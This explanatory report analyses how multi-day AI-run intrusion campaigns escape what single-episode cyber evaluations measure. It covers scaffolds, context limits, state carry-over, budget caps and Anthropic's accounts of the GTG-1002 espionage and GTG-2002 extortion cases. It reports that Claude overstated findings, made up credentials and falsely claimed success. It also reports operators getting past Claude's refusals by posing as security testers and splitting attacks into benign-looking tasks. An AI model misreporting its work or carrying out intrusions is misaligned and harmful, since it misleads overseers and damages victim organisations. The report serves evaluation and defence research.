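# Multi-day AI-run intrusions and the limits of single-episode cyber evaluations

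## How does an intrusion campaign differ from an evaluation episode?

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, usually to steal data, extort money or watch the owner over time. AI agents now do some of this work, and sometimes most of it. According to MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, a group with likely ties to China used AI agents against about thirty organisations in September 2025, with little human involvement. A campaign is an effort like this one, which its operators pursue over many sessions and often against several targets. A session is one continuous run of an agent.

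Governments and AI companies use evaluations to test the same abilities in advance. Usually, the evaluator gives an agent a task in a freshly built environment, lets it work until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a cap, and records a score. Each scored run is called an episode. Afterwards the evaluator discards the environment and the agent's records, and the next episode starts from nothing. In a campaign, the intruders can use what they found days earlier.

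### Agents, scaffolds and the context window

A large language model takes in and produces text as tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. By itself it cannot open a file or connect to a server. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop".

The scaffold is the software that runs the loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back for the model's next request. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the scaffold stops it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the scaffold together. The company's model Opus 4.5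 first scored 42% on one research benchmark, then 95% after its engineers fixed faulty tasks and grading and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold.

Everything a model works from must fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose smallest context window was 200,000 tokens. Larger windows help only partly. A model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills.

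Long tasks overflow any window of this size. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rough magnitudes based on data from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. Dividing these totals by the window size can overstate how often the window fills, because evaluators often count input tokens, and the model processes much of the same text again at every turn. Even so, an agent on a week-long task will fill the window repeatedly.

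Engineers have several ways around this. One is compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the run can continue. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold prompted the model for a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The risk is that the summary omits something needed later, such as an account name that led nowhere in the first hour but matters in the tenth.

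The scaffold can also clear the window and start a new session, with a fresh agent working from a handover file. An engineer at Anthropic found this necessary with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit. The later Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and he could run a whole software project as one session with compaction. The number of sessions therefore depends on the model and the scaffold as well as the job.

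In ordinary use, a model's parameters do not change as it works, so nothing from a finished session stays in the model. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A later session can therefore build only on what exists outside the model. State is everything that earlier work leaves for later work, including notes, credentials, access and changes to the target. Carry-over is an agent's use of state from an earlier session.

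### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders begin with reconnaissance, finding out which machines the target exposes to the internet, what software those machines run and who works for the target. Then they need a way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders got in through software flaws in 32% of those cases, by deceiving someone over the phone in 11%, and through an earlier break-in in 10%.

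The first machine rarely holds what the intruders came for, so they move through the network. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, explains why this is hard in *CyScenarioBench*, a description of one of its tests. The intruders have to keep track of which credentials open which machines, decide when to move on and when to dig deeper, and avoid setting off alarms. The last stage is collection, when they find the valuable data, gather it and copy it out. In practice the stages repeat, since every new machine requires more reconnaissance.

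Human operations of this kind take days to months. Investigators measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Intruders who used one backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Dwell time includes idle days, so it is a poor guide to how much labour an intrusion takes.

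Intruders spend some of that time working slowly and quietly to avoid attention, and some of it waiting. Spies who read traffic as it crosses a network get passwords and documents only when the target's staff send them, so working faster would not shorten the wait. Many spies also stay to collect future documents. Criminals who want a ransom have less reason to linger. Often one group breaks in and passes the access to another. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

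### Tasks, ranges and episodes

The older kind of cyber test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security exercise that the player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. CTFs suit evaluators because scoring only requires an automatic check of whether the agent found the flag. Each task is self-contained and exercises a skill such as taking apart a program or attacking a website. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said the institute had begun to build something larger because CTFs lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

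A cyber range is a larger evaluation that simulates a network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, and the evaluator scores an agent by how many it completes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. A range is much closer to an intrusion than a CTF is, but two large differences remain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes clear that the agent starts with initial access to the network and that nobody defends it.

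Some of Irregular's scenarios go further and include simulated employees the agent can try to deceive and monitoring tools that respond to it. The company sorts its tests into single tasks, multi-step paths, and "campaign-level" tests, which are full simulated attacks with many possible paths. A campaign-level test is still an episode if the evaluator runs it once from a fresh environment and then discards everything.

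Every episode has a budget, which limits how many turns of the loop, how many tokens, or how much clock time or money an agent may use. Budgets keep tests affordable and comparable, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains, but they rest on the assumption that a larger budget would not change the result much. They also vary widely, and AISI alone has used caps from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens.

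Evaluators clear the agent's records and reset the test environment between episodes. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a manual page for the institute's evaluation software, describes how each test item gets its own sandbox, an isolated environment, so that work on one item cannot affect another. This makes statistical sense because leftover files can make several runs fail for the same reason, and can also raise scores. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the change history left by previous runs. The engineers rightly treated this as a flaw in the test, since they wanted independent measurements. In a campaign, it would be normal for an agent to use information left from earlier work.

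One of the two main ways evaluators report results from many episodes is as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under a low token cap. The 16 minutes measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent ran, so a horizon of a week would not mean that anyone had watched an agent work for a week.

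A capability curve plots a model's success rate against the budget it was given. For a task that a run either solves or fails, McFadyen and colleagues construct it this way. Let s be a run's final score, 1 or 0, and let κ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of t tokens the run counts as

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. Suppose that three runs out of five solve a task, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens. The curve stands at 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 8 million. An evaluator who had capped the runs at 2 million would have reported 20%.

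The curve shows how performance changes with more spending within one episode. Its five runs share nothing, so it doesn't show how an agent would perform if it began with another run's notes. McFadyen and colleagues classify CTFs and ranges as "stateful" tasks, meaning that the environment keeps its changes from one tool call to the next. These changes build up during an episode, but the reset removes them.

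### Where state can live

State can live in four places: the model's context, files that the scaffold keeps, the target, and the memory of the human operator.

The context is the text currently in the window. The scaffold's files include notes, summaries and logs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of events outside both the context window and the sandbox. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last event. Several agents can also share such files, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes. State on the target consists of open accounts, credentials that still work and software that the intruder left running. The operator may remember which victim matters most, or what failed last month and why. This memory is probably the hardest part to reconstruct afterwards, because no log records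 it.

A hypothetical case shows how the four differ. On Monday an agent breaks into a haulage firm's network. It finds a file server's password in an old document and uses it to create its own account. It records the password and the account in a notes file, with a list of machines it hasn't tried yet. That evening the operator reads the notes and remembers from another job that firms like this one keep their contracts with the accounts department. Then the session ends.

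On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty context. The agent reads the notes and logs in with Monday's account. The operator tells it to find the accounts department's server, and it starts looking. If the firm has closed the account since Monday, the notes are out of date, and the agent has to discover that and find another way in.

Suppose Monday's work was an episode in a cyber range. When it ends, the evaluator deletes the notes and rebuilds the network from a stored copy, which removes the agent's new account. The old document containing the password is back where it was, and the next agent has to find it again.

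| Where state lives | In the example | After the session ends | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | The text of Monday's work | Gone | Gone |
| Scaffold's files | Notes and list of machines | Still there | Gone |
| Target | New account, working password | Still there until the firm acts | Account gone; password works, but the next agent must find it |
| Operator's memory | Where the contracts are likely to be | Still there | Still there, but the evaluator does not pass it on |

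Resetting a test environment clears only what the evaluator controls. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, for example, agents in a July 2026 cyber test with internet access found and reused accounts that another agent had left on a public website.

An episode's score is evidence of what an agent can do from a cold start, in one run, within a budget. Raising the budget gives evidence about longer work, but it doesn't show whether an agent can use last week's notes well, notice that they are out of date, or return to an account it opened days earlier. A campaign might therefore succeed where every episode failed. Episodes can also overstate what an agent could do in a campaign. An agent that finishes a range was given its first access and met no defenders, so it might get nowhere against a firm that watches its own network. A campaign's success may also be partly due to the operator, whom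 most evaluations leave out.

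## What limits do cyber evaluations set, and what does each one cut off?

An evaluator can set several limits on an episode at once, each of which cuts off a different kind of work, and the run ends at the first one it reaches. AISI's *inspect ai*, a reference page for the institute's evaluation software, lists separate settings for messages, turns, tokens, clock time and cost. Evaluators can also restrict how many answers an agent submits.

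### Turns

A turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop. Turns are easy to count, and researchers often use them to hold the budget constant when they compare models.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 15 turns for each of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. The hardest task had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The agent saw only its instructions and its last three turns, so by turn 6 it had lost anything learned on turn 2 that it hadn't copied into its running log. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

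Later benchmarks allowed more turns. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), in which agents attack copies of real web applications, doubled the limit to 30 turns because the tasks needed more exploration. *CyberGym* (2025), in which agents reproduce known software flaws, allowed 100. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allowed 150 turns for attacks on websites and 500 for moving through simulated company networks.

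A turn limit mostly cuts off exploration. Liu and colleagues built networks with 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack. Agents wasted many turns on machines with no weakness to exploit. An intruder with more time could rule these out one by one and continue the attack.

The same number of turns can also allow very different amounts of work. In CVE-Bench, one scaffold used a single agent, and another used a supervising agent that sent instructions to a team of specialists. Each instruction could start a lot of work. Both scaffolds had 30 turns, but when the agents had no description of the flaw, the team read about 627,000 tokens per task and the single agent about 142,000.

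### Tokens

A token limit tracks the amount of computing used more closely. In its estimates of how fast models are improving, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per CTF task so that it could compare models released at different times. It also needed the limit because, without it, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. AISI has allowed 50 million tokens on its harder CTF tasks.

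Cybench instead limited each turn to 6,000 input tokens and, for most models, 2,000 output tokens. That allows at most 120,000 tokens over 15 turns, about a twentieth of AISI's lower limit.

When the evaluator counts everything the model reads, a token limit bites harder as the run goes on. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the running text and the model rereads all of it every time. Turn n then costs 2,000n tokens, and N turns cost

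2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 1,000 × N(N + 1).

A limit of 2.5 million tokens ends this run after 49 turns. Doubling the limit to 5 million adds only 21 turns, because later turns use more tokens. Compaction slows this growth in tokens per turn.

A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task scales with the time a skilled human needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If one task takes a human twice as long as another, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for it. The same limit can therefore have no effect on short tasks but stop every run at a long one before it finishes.

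### Clock time

A time limit lets evaluators schedule their machines and ends runs that hang. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working attacks, allowed two hours per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on 24%.

How much an agent gets done in two hours depends partly on how fast its provider runs the model. Liu and colleagues also set a two-hour limit in their company networks. Runs with Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 40 million tokens in 92 minutes, while runs with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, used 18 million in 111 minutes. Because the GLM average is so close to two hours, many of those runs probably hit the limit.

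AISI's software can correct for some of this by limiting working time, which its *inspect ai.util* defines as clock time minus waiting, such as the delay before a retry when a provider is refusing requests. An example in AISI's *setting limits* allows at most ten minutes of working time and half an hour of clock time, and stops any single command after three minutes.

These corrections account for delays on the evaluator's side, but not for waiting as a tactic. An intruder might pause for days so that nobody connects two suspicious logins, or wait for an administrator to sign in. Under a two-hour limit, an agent that did either would get the same score as one that had crashed.

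### Money

A spending limit directly controls the evaluator's bill. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run, but the cost adds up over repeated runs. The AISI suite that McFadyen and colleagues analysed has 71 CTF tasks with five runs each, which at $10 a run would cost about $3,550 per model. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. To compare four scaffolds, it gave one a budget of $2 per task and set the limits of the others so that they would cost about the same.

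A limit on the number of attempts cuts off persistence, which matters because some attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. On one Irregular task, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run. Although 1.7% looks close to failure, the expected cost per success was about $224, which many criminals could afford. For tasks that no run solves, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.

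*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that security evaluations commonly grant generous budgets, while in real operations every step and tool call costs something. Both points can hold, because a score at a low limit is evidence about what an attacker could do cheaply, and a score at a high limit is evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. Prices also fall, so a $2 limit buys more work each year.

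### Submissions

In a CTF, a limit on submissions stops the agent from guessing at flags until one is right. In Cybench, an agent could submit one answer, and a wrong one ended the run. McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly ran tests outside cybersecurity, allowed up to 999 submissions. In half of those runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. They ended a run when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent, to prevent endless repetition.

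An agent allowed only one answer can't recover from a mistake. Real intruders can usually tell from the target's response whether a password works and try something else if it doesn't, although repeated failures may set off an alarm. CyberGym is closer to these conditions because its agents can submit a trial input, see whether the program crashes, and revise the input as often as their turn limit allows.

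Software can also apply a limit wrongly. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that run on AISI's software. Its page *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* records that, until a correction in May 2026, the code treated each challenge's turn limit as a limit on submissions.

### The limits side by side

The table below uses each evaluator's own account of its main tests. "Not stated" means that the account doesn't give a limit, though the evaluator may still have set one. Some accounts give no limits at all. For example, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models have begun to solve challenges in the company's private Atomic Tasks set that were out of reach under its "evaluation constraints", but does not say what those constraints are.

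| Benchmark | Turns | Tokens | Clock time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Zhang and colleagues | 15 | 6,000 in and 2,000 out per turn | Not stated | Not stated |
| CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues | 30 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *CyberGym* | 100 | About 2,000 out per turn | Not stated | About $2 per task when comparing scaffolds |
| AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues | 150 for websites, 500 for networks | Not stated | 2 hours | Not stated |
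| *ExploitGym* | Not stated | Not stated | 2 hours | Mentioned, no amount given |
| CTF suite in trend estimates, AISI | Not stated | 2.5 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| CTF suite, harder tasks, AISI | Not stated | 50 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two example tasks, Irregular | 100 for one, 1,000 for the other | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Atomic Tasks, Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

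These limits are hard to rank by strictness because converting turns or hours into tokens requires measurement. McFadyen and colleagues ran their own agents on two software benchmarks with published limits in turns or clock time, and counted the tokens the agents had used by the point where the limit would have applied.

Budgets can also differ between runs of the same benchmark. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cyber models, describes CyberGym runs with compaction and no fixed turn limit. It compares its results with figures that other developers reported for their own models, so the runs in one chart may have had different budgets. The same problem affects comparisons over time. According to Irregular, which drew largely on developers' own reports, the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Models certainly improved, but looser limits may account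 for part of the rise.

### Why a capped score is a lower bound

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent can solve five tasks using 0.5, 2, 8, 30 and 60 million tokens respectively. The evaluator runs each task once and stops any run that reaches a token cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Tasks solved | Score | Tokens spent in total | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 | 40% | 10 million | 5 million |
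| 10 million | 3 | 60% | 30.5 million | 10.2 million |
| 50 million | 4 | 80% | 90.5 million | 22.6 million |

The agent is the same in every row, and it would score 100% with a cap of 60 million tokens. At 2.5 million, the evaluator records three unfinished runs as failures. A larger cap can turn an unfinished run into a success but cannot undo an earlier success, so the capped score is a lower bound on what the agent would score with more tokens. AISI saw this with GPT-5.5, which solved one of the longest CTF tasks on every attempt once the institute removed the 2.5 million token cap.

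The last column is relevant to choosing a cap. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That works for a single task, because a cap that is too low produces no successes and one that is too high spends budget on runs that won't succeed. For the five tasks together, the smallest cap in the table has the lowest cost per success, but it is too low for three tasks that the agent can solve. An evaluator who wants to know the limits of a model's ability should therefore calculate the cost separately for each task, or at least for tasks of similar length.

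If evaluators publish how many runs hit the cap, readers can also work out an upper bound on the success rate those runs would have had with unlimited time. It is the share of runs that succeeded plus the share that the cap stopped. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 13%, and ran out of time on 36%. With more time, its score could have stayed at 13% or risen as high as 49% if every unfinished run had succeeded. The AgentCyberRange software records whether each run ended in success, at the turn limit or at the time limit, so its users can make the same calculation.

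Other failures would remain even with a larger budget. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks and spent only 14 minutes per task on average. It often stopped because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit, so more time would not have helped. A model can also keep working without making progress. In a rerun with six hours per task, the older Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks long after the second hour.

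CyberGym defends its 100-turn cap on similar grounds. With Claude Sonnet 4, most successes came between turns 20 and 80, while nearly half of all runs ended without success between turns 80 and 100. The paper concludes that 100 turns are enough for most solvable problems and save money on intractable ones. This model would probably have gained little from a few more turns. But nobody can tell from a run that stopped at turn 100 whether its task was intractable, and a limit that suited a model from 2025 may be too low for its successors.

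The bound applies only to the same model, scaffold and tasks, and it assumes that the agent would work the same way under a larger cap. An agent that knows it has only 15 turns might take shortcuts it would otherwise avoid. With five runs per task, the measured rate can also exceed the model's true rate at that budget by chance.

### Why a larger budget does not undo the reset

A cap limits how long one run lasts, while a reset prevents any run from building on another. Both keep an agent from doing prolonged work, so they are easy to confuse, but an evaluator can change either one without changing the other.

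Resetting the environment between runs keeps them independent and helps with containment, since nothing the agent planted survives. Liu and colleagues give every run its own copy of the target and remove it afterwards. This cuts off learning from earlier runs, including failed ones. In one of their networks, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable server with a standard tool and failed. In another run, it wrote its own attack program and got in. It had to choose its method in each run without knowing what had happened in the other.

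Their results also allow an estimate of how much work the runs repeated. GPT-5.5 attacked the test websites three times and found an average of 16.06% of the 110 flaws, which makes 53 finds in all. These covered only 31 different flaws, so 22 of the finds were repeats from another run. If the agent had been given the earlier results, it could have spent that effort looking for other flaws. Independent runs do have an advantage, since each may try something new, and the three together found 31 flaws while the average run found about 18.

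The task that needs 60 million tokens shows how the two restrictions interact. Suppose an evaluator gives it six runs of 10 million tokens each. The total is enough, but every run starts from the beginning and stops about a sixth of the way through, so all six fail. The evaluator can either raise the cap to 60 million and let one run finish, or keep the cap and drop the reset, so that each session continues from the state the last one left. The second option might need somewhat more than six sessions, because the agent has to spend tokens reading its notes and checking that they are still correct.

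Even a very large time cap does not remove the reset between episodes. Some machines in AgentCyberRange restart during the two-hour run, which tests whether the agent has set up access that survives a restart. If the evaluator allowed a month instead, the agent could keep that access for a month, but the next run would still begin without it. Similarly, an agent that found a password at one company in one episode could not use it at a second company in the next, even if the same password worked there.

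## How did the 2025 espionage campaign keep its state across days?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Nobody reset anything between the group's sessions, so the campaign gives a look at how agents use state that an evaluator would have deleted. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and nearly all other published accounts rely on it or on statements by the company's staff.

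### Who did what

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. They built their own software, which Anthropic calls a framework, around these tools. Operators entered targets, and the framework set Claude to work on several in parallel, with a separate context for each.

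Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that the group had a network of many accounts, which used separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

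Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved three kinds of step: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take and keep. Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2025) puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one target, in which case 30 targets would have required at most 180 decisions. The real number was probably much lower, because most attempts failed.

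Two timed examples show how Claude and the operator divided the work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours. It examined a target, found a flaw and wrote an attack, then used the attack to get in and look around. The operator spent 2–10 minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours on a database. It logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created an account for later use, sorted the data by intelligence value and wrote a summary. The operator spent 5–20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. If the longer runs needed the longer reviews, Claude worked for 18 to 30 minutes for each minute the operator spent.

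Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The company then banned accounts over the next ten days, so the confirmed activity lasted about 24 days at most. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it took lunch breaks. AI agents don't need these breaks, so the work probably paused whenever nobody was there to start or approve the next step. If so, the campaign was interrupted every evening and had to resume the next morning.

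### Who remembered?

Anthropic describes in three places how the campaign resumed, and each time it gives the credit to something different.

According to one passage in Anthropic's report, the framework's orchestration logic, the code that decides which task comes next, kept track of each attack, moved it from stage to stage and combined results from many sessions. If so, Claude had to remember very little. It could receive one narrow task, along with whatever facts the software included, and send back a result. This fits Anthropic's account of how the operators deceived Claude, which carried out its tasks without access to the wider malicious context and so could hardly have kept track of the whole attack itself.

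Anthropic writes that Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so the operators did not have to reconstruct progress by hand. A model keeps nothing from a finished session, so something outside it must have put the earlier text back into the context window. That could have been Claude Code, the group's framework or a set of notes, but Anthropic does not specify which.

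Throughout the campaign, Claude wrote structured text files that listed the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, the methods it had used and how far each attack had got. Anthropic says these files let the campaign resume after interruptions and let one operator take over from another. In its web summary, Anthropic adds that the files would help the framework plan the next stage. A new session of Claude may well have read the files too, but Anthropic gives no example of this.

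| Credited with the memory | What stored the state | What Claude contributed | What an evaluator would need to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration software | The group's own program | Results of single tasks | The model together with that program |
| Claude's lasting context | Earlier text, reloaded by unstated means | Continuing from the reloaded text | Whether the model picks up a job correctly after a break |
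| Structured files | Files on disk | The records themselves | Whether the model's notes are accurate and useful to a later reader |

The three descriptions are compatible. Most likely, Claude wrote the records, the framework stored them and passed parts of them to later sessions, and the operators read them before making decisions. What evaluators should test depends on how much each contributed. If the framework was mostly responsible for preserving state, another capable model might have served the group equally well, and a test of Claude in a standard scaffold would miss much of what made the campaign work. If the campaign depended on Claude's notes, evaluators should measure the model's ability to keep good notes.

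Some evidence suggests that the framework and the operators kept the campaign's state. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. He also said that after reconnaissance, Claude sent a list of its findings to a person and did not continue until that person had reviewed it. But Anthropic also describes Claude as the orchestration system that broke attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude, so one instance may have done some of the planning that Anthropic elsewhere attributes to software.

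Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. It could presumably tell that old findings had reappeared in a new session, but it would have had to infer which program had put them there. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* places the persistent state on dedicated servers run by the attackers. That claim seems to come from Anthropic's remarks about the servers that linked Claude to its tools, so it is not independent evidence.

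The group also left state on its targets, including the new database account. Anthropic has evidence that once the group had collected the intelligence it wanted, it passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. Those teams would not have needed Claude or its notes. Banning the group's accounts stopped it from using Claude, but the organisations that Anthropic warned had to close the access themselves.

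### Would test episodes have missed only the joins?

Both timed examples are short for a campaign. Either would have fit within the six-hour rerun of *ExploitGym*, although the benchmark's usual two-hour limit would have cut off the longer runs. Anthropic gives no token counts, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 used about 26 million tokens an hour in tests by Liu and colleagues. At that rate, a four-hour run would use 104 million tokens and a six-hour run 157 million, both above AISI's highest cap of 100 million. This is only a rough guide because the espionage group used different models and software, but most of these runs would fit into an episode with generous limits.

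That suggests evaluators could have observed every block of Claude's work and missed only how one block connected to the next. The database example supports this. It begins with credentials from an earlier stage, which an evaluator would have to give the agent. Claude also created an account that would be useful only in a later session, and a reset between sessions would have deleted it.

But we don't know how reliably Claude completed the blocks. Anthropic chose the two examples, both of which describe successful work, and does not report how many other blocks failed or at what stage the unsuccessful attacks stopped. Suppose that five of the 30 attacks succeeded, and that each success required four blocks in a row, all equally likely to succeed. Since 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17, a 64% success rate per block would produce this result even if Claude always joined the blocks perfectly. The low success rate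 of the attacks is therefore no evidence that joining the blocks was difficult.

The operator and the framework also helped the model connect the campaign's stages. In the first example, the operator approved the attack after Claude had written it and before Claude used it. An evaluation that kept an agent's notes but changed nothing else would still lack the person who approved each stage and the framework that started the next one.

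Finally, an episode usually has one target environment, and this group had about 30 targets. An agent that gets into one network in six would look weak on a benchmark, but at that rate it would get into five of 30 organisations, which may be plenty for an intelligence service. Evaluators can calculate this from ordinary episode scores without observing any carry-over between episodes.

### Invented findings and detection

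Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude also claimed to have succeeded when it had failed, and that the operators had to spend time checking its results. When a campaign keeps records, a false entry from one session can mislead later ones.

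The approval points therefore also gave the person authorising the next step a chance to catch errors. CyberScoop counted at least four places in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work. Anthropic writes that all of Claude's claims required careful validation, but its examples allow as little as two minutes to review an hour or more of work, so it is unclear how thorough these checks were. A person can try a password in seconds, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes longer. Either the operators checked only the main points, or they did some of the checking in time that Anthropic didn't count.

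In a CTF, the automatic check would catch an invented flag. On a real target, a failed login shows that a password is wrong, but the agent gets no such signal if it wrongly labels a document secret or overlooks a more important server.

According to Anthropic, the campaign's length also eventually led to its detection, when one of the company's automated systems raised an alert and its staff began to investigate. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, deceived the model and broken the attack into pieces that each looked benign, though together they formed a broad pattern of misuse. Splitting the attack thus got each task past Claude's safeguards but left a trail of related requests that grew with each day of work.

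An agent in a single episode faces no such risk. But the warning came from Anthropic, which supplied the model. Anthropic does not report that any target noticed the intruders first. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could work for weeks without a supplier watching. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state group to build something in-house for this reason. She suspected the hackers wanted people to see them, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, but the group's choice of a closely monitored American service needs some explanation.

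### The extortion case of summer 2025

A few months earlier, a criminal had used Claude Code differently, stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victims paid a ransom. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) labels the case GTG-2002 and calls the method "vibe hacking". The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

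The best-documented state in this campaign is a file of standing instructions that gave Claude the same background in every interaction. In it, the criminal wrote a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and an order to keep logs of what Claude did. Anthropic also published a simulated example of the summaries Claude produced of its work. It lists the targets already abandoned, the current main target and the purpose of the work, which is roughly what a new session would need to continue.

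| | GTG-2002, extortion | GTG-1002, espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a month for the 17 organisations | About 24 days at most, as far as confirmed |
| Targets | At least 17 potentially affected | About 30, with a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Role of people | One criminal, who directed the work | Operators who chose targets and approved key steps |
| Records | Standing instructions, logs and summaries | Framework's own records and files written by Claude |
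| Outcome | Stolen data and ransom demands | Stolen data, and access passed to other teams |

In November, Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation because people had directed the earlier extortion much more closely. But in August, it had written that the criminal behind the extortion used Claude to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and which data to take. Klein went further, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in an interview with The Verge quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

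Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal stayed at the keyboard and gave frequent instructions while Claude worked out how to follow them. But Anthropic never gave a percentage for the extortion case, so outsiders can't tell how much autonomy increased between the summer and September. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, finds that every class of attacker the company investigated has since adopted the espionage group's way of working.

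### The dispute over the 80–90% figure

Anthropic's staff have described the 80–90% figure as a share of different quantities. The full report applies it to "tactical" work and says people account for 10–20% of total effort. The web summary applies it to the campaign. Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's tasks, and his spoken statement applies it to the work that people previously had to do. These shares can differ. For example, one person could approve six steps in half an hour and account for a large share of the tasks but very little of the time.

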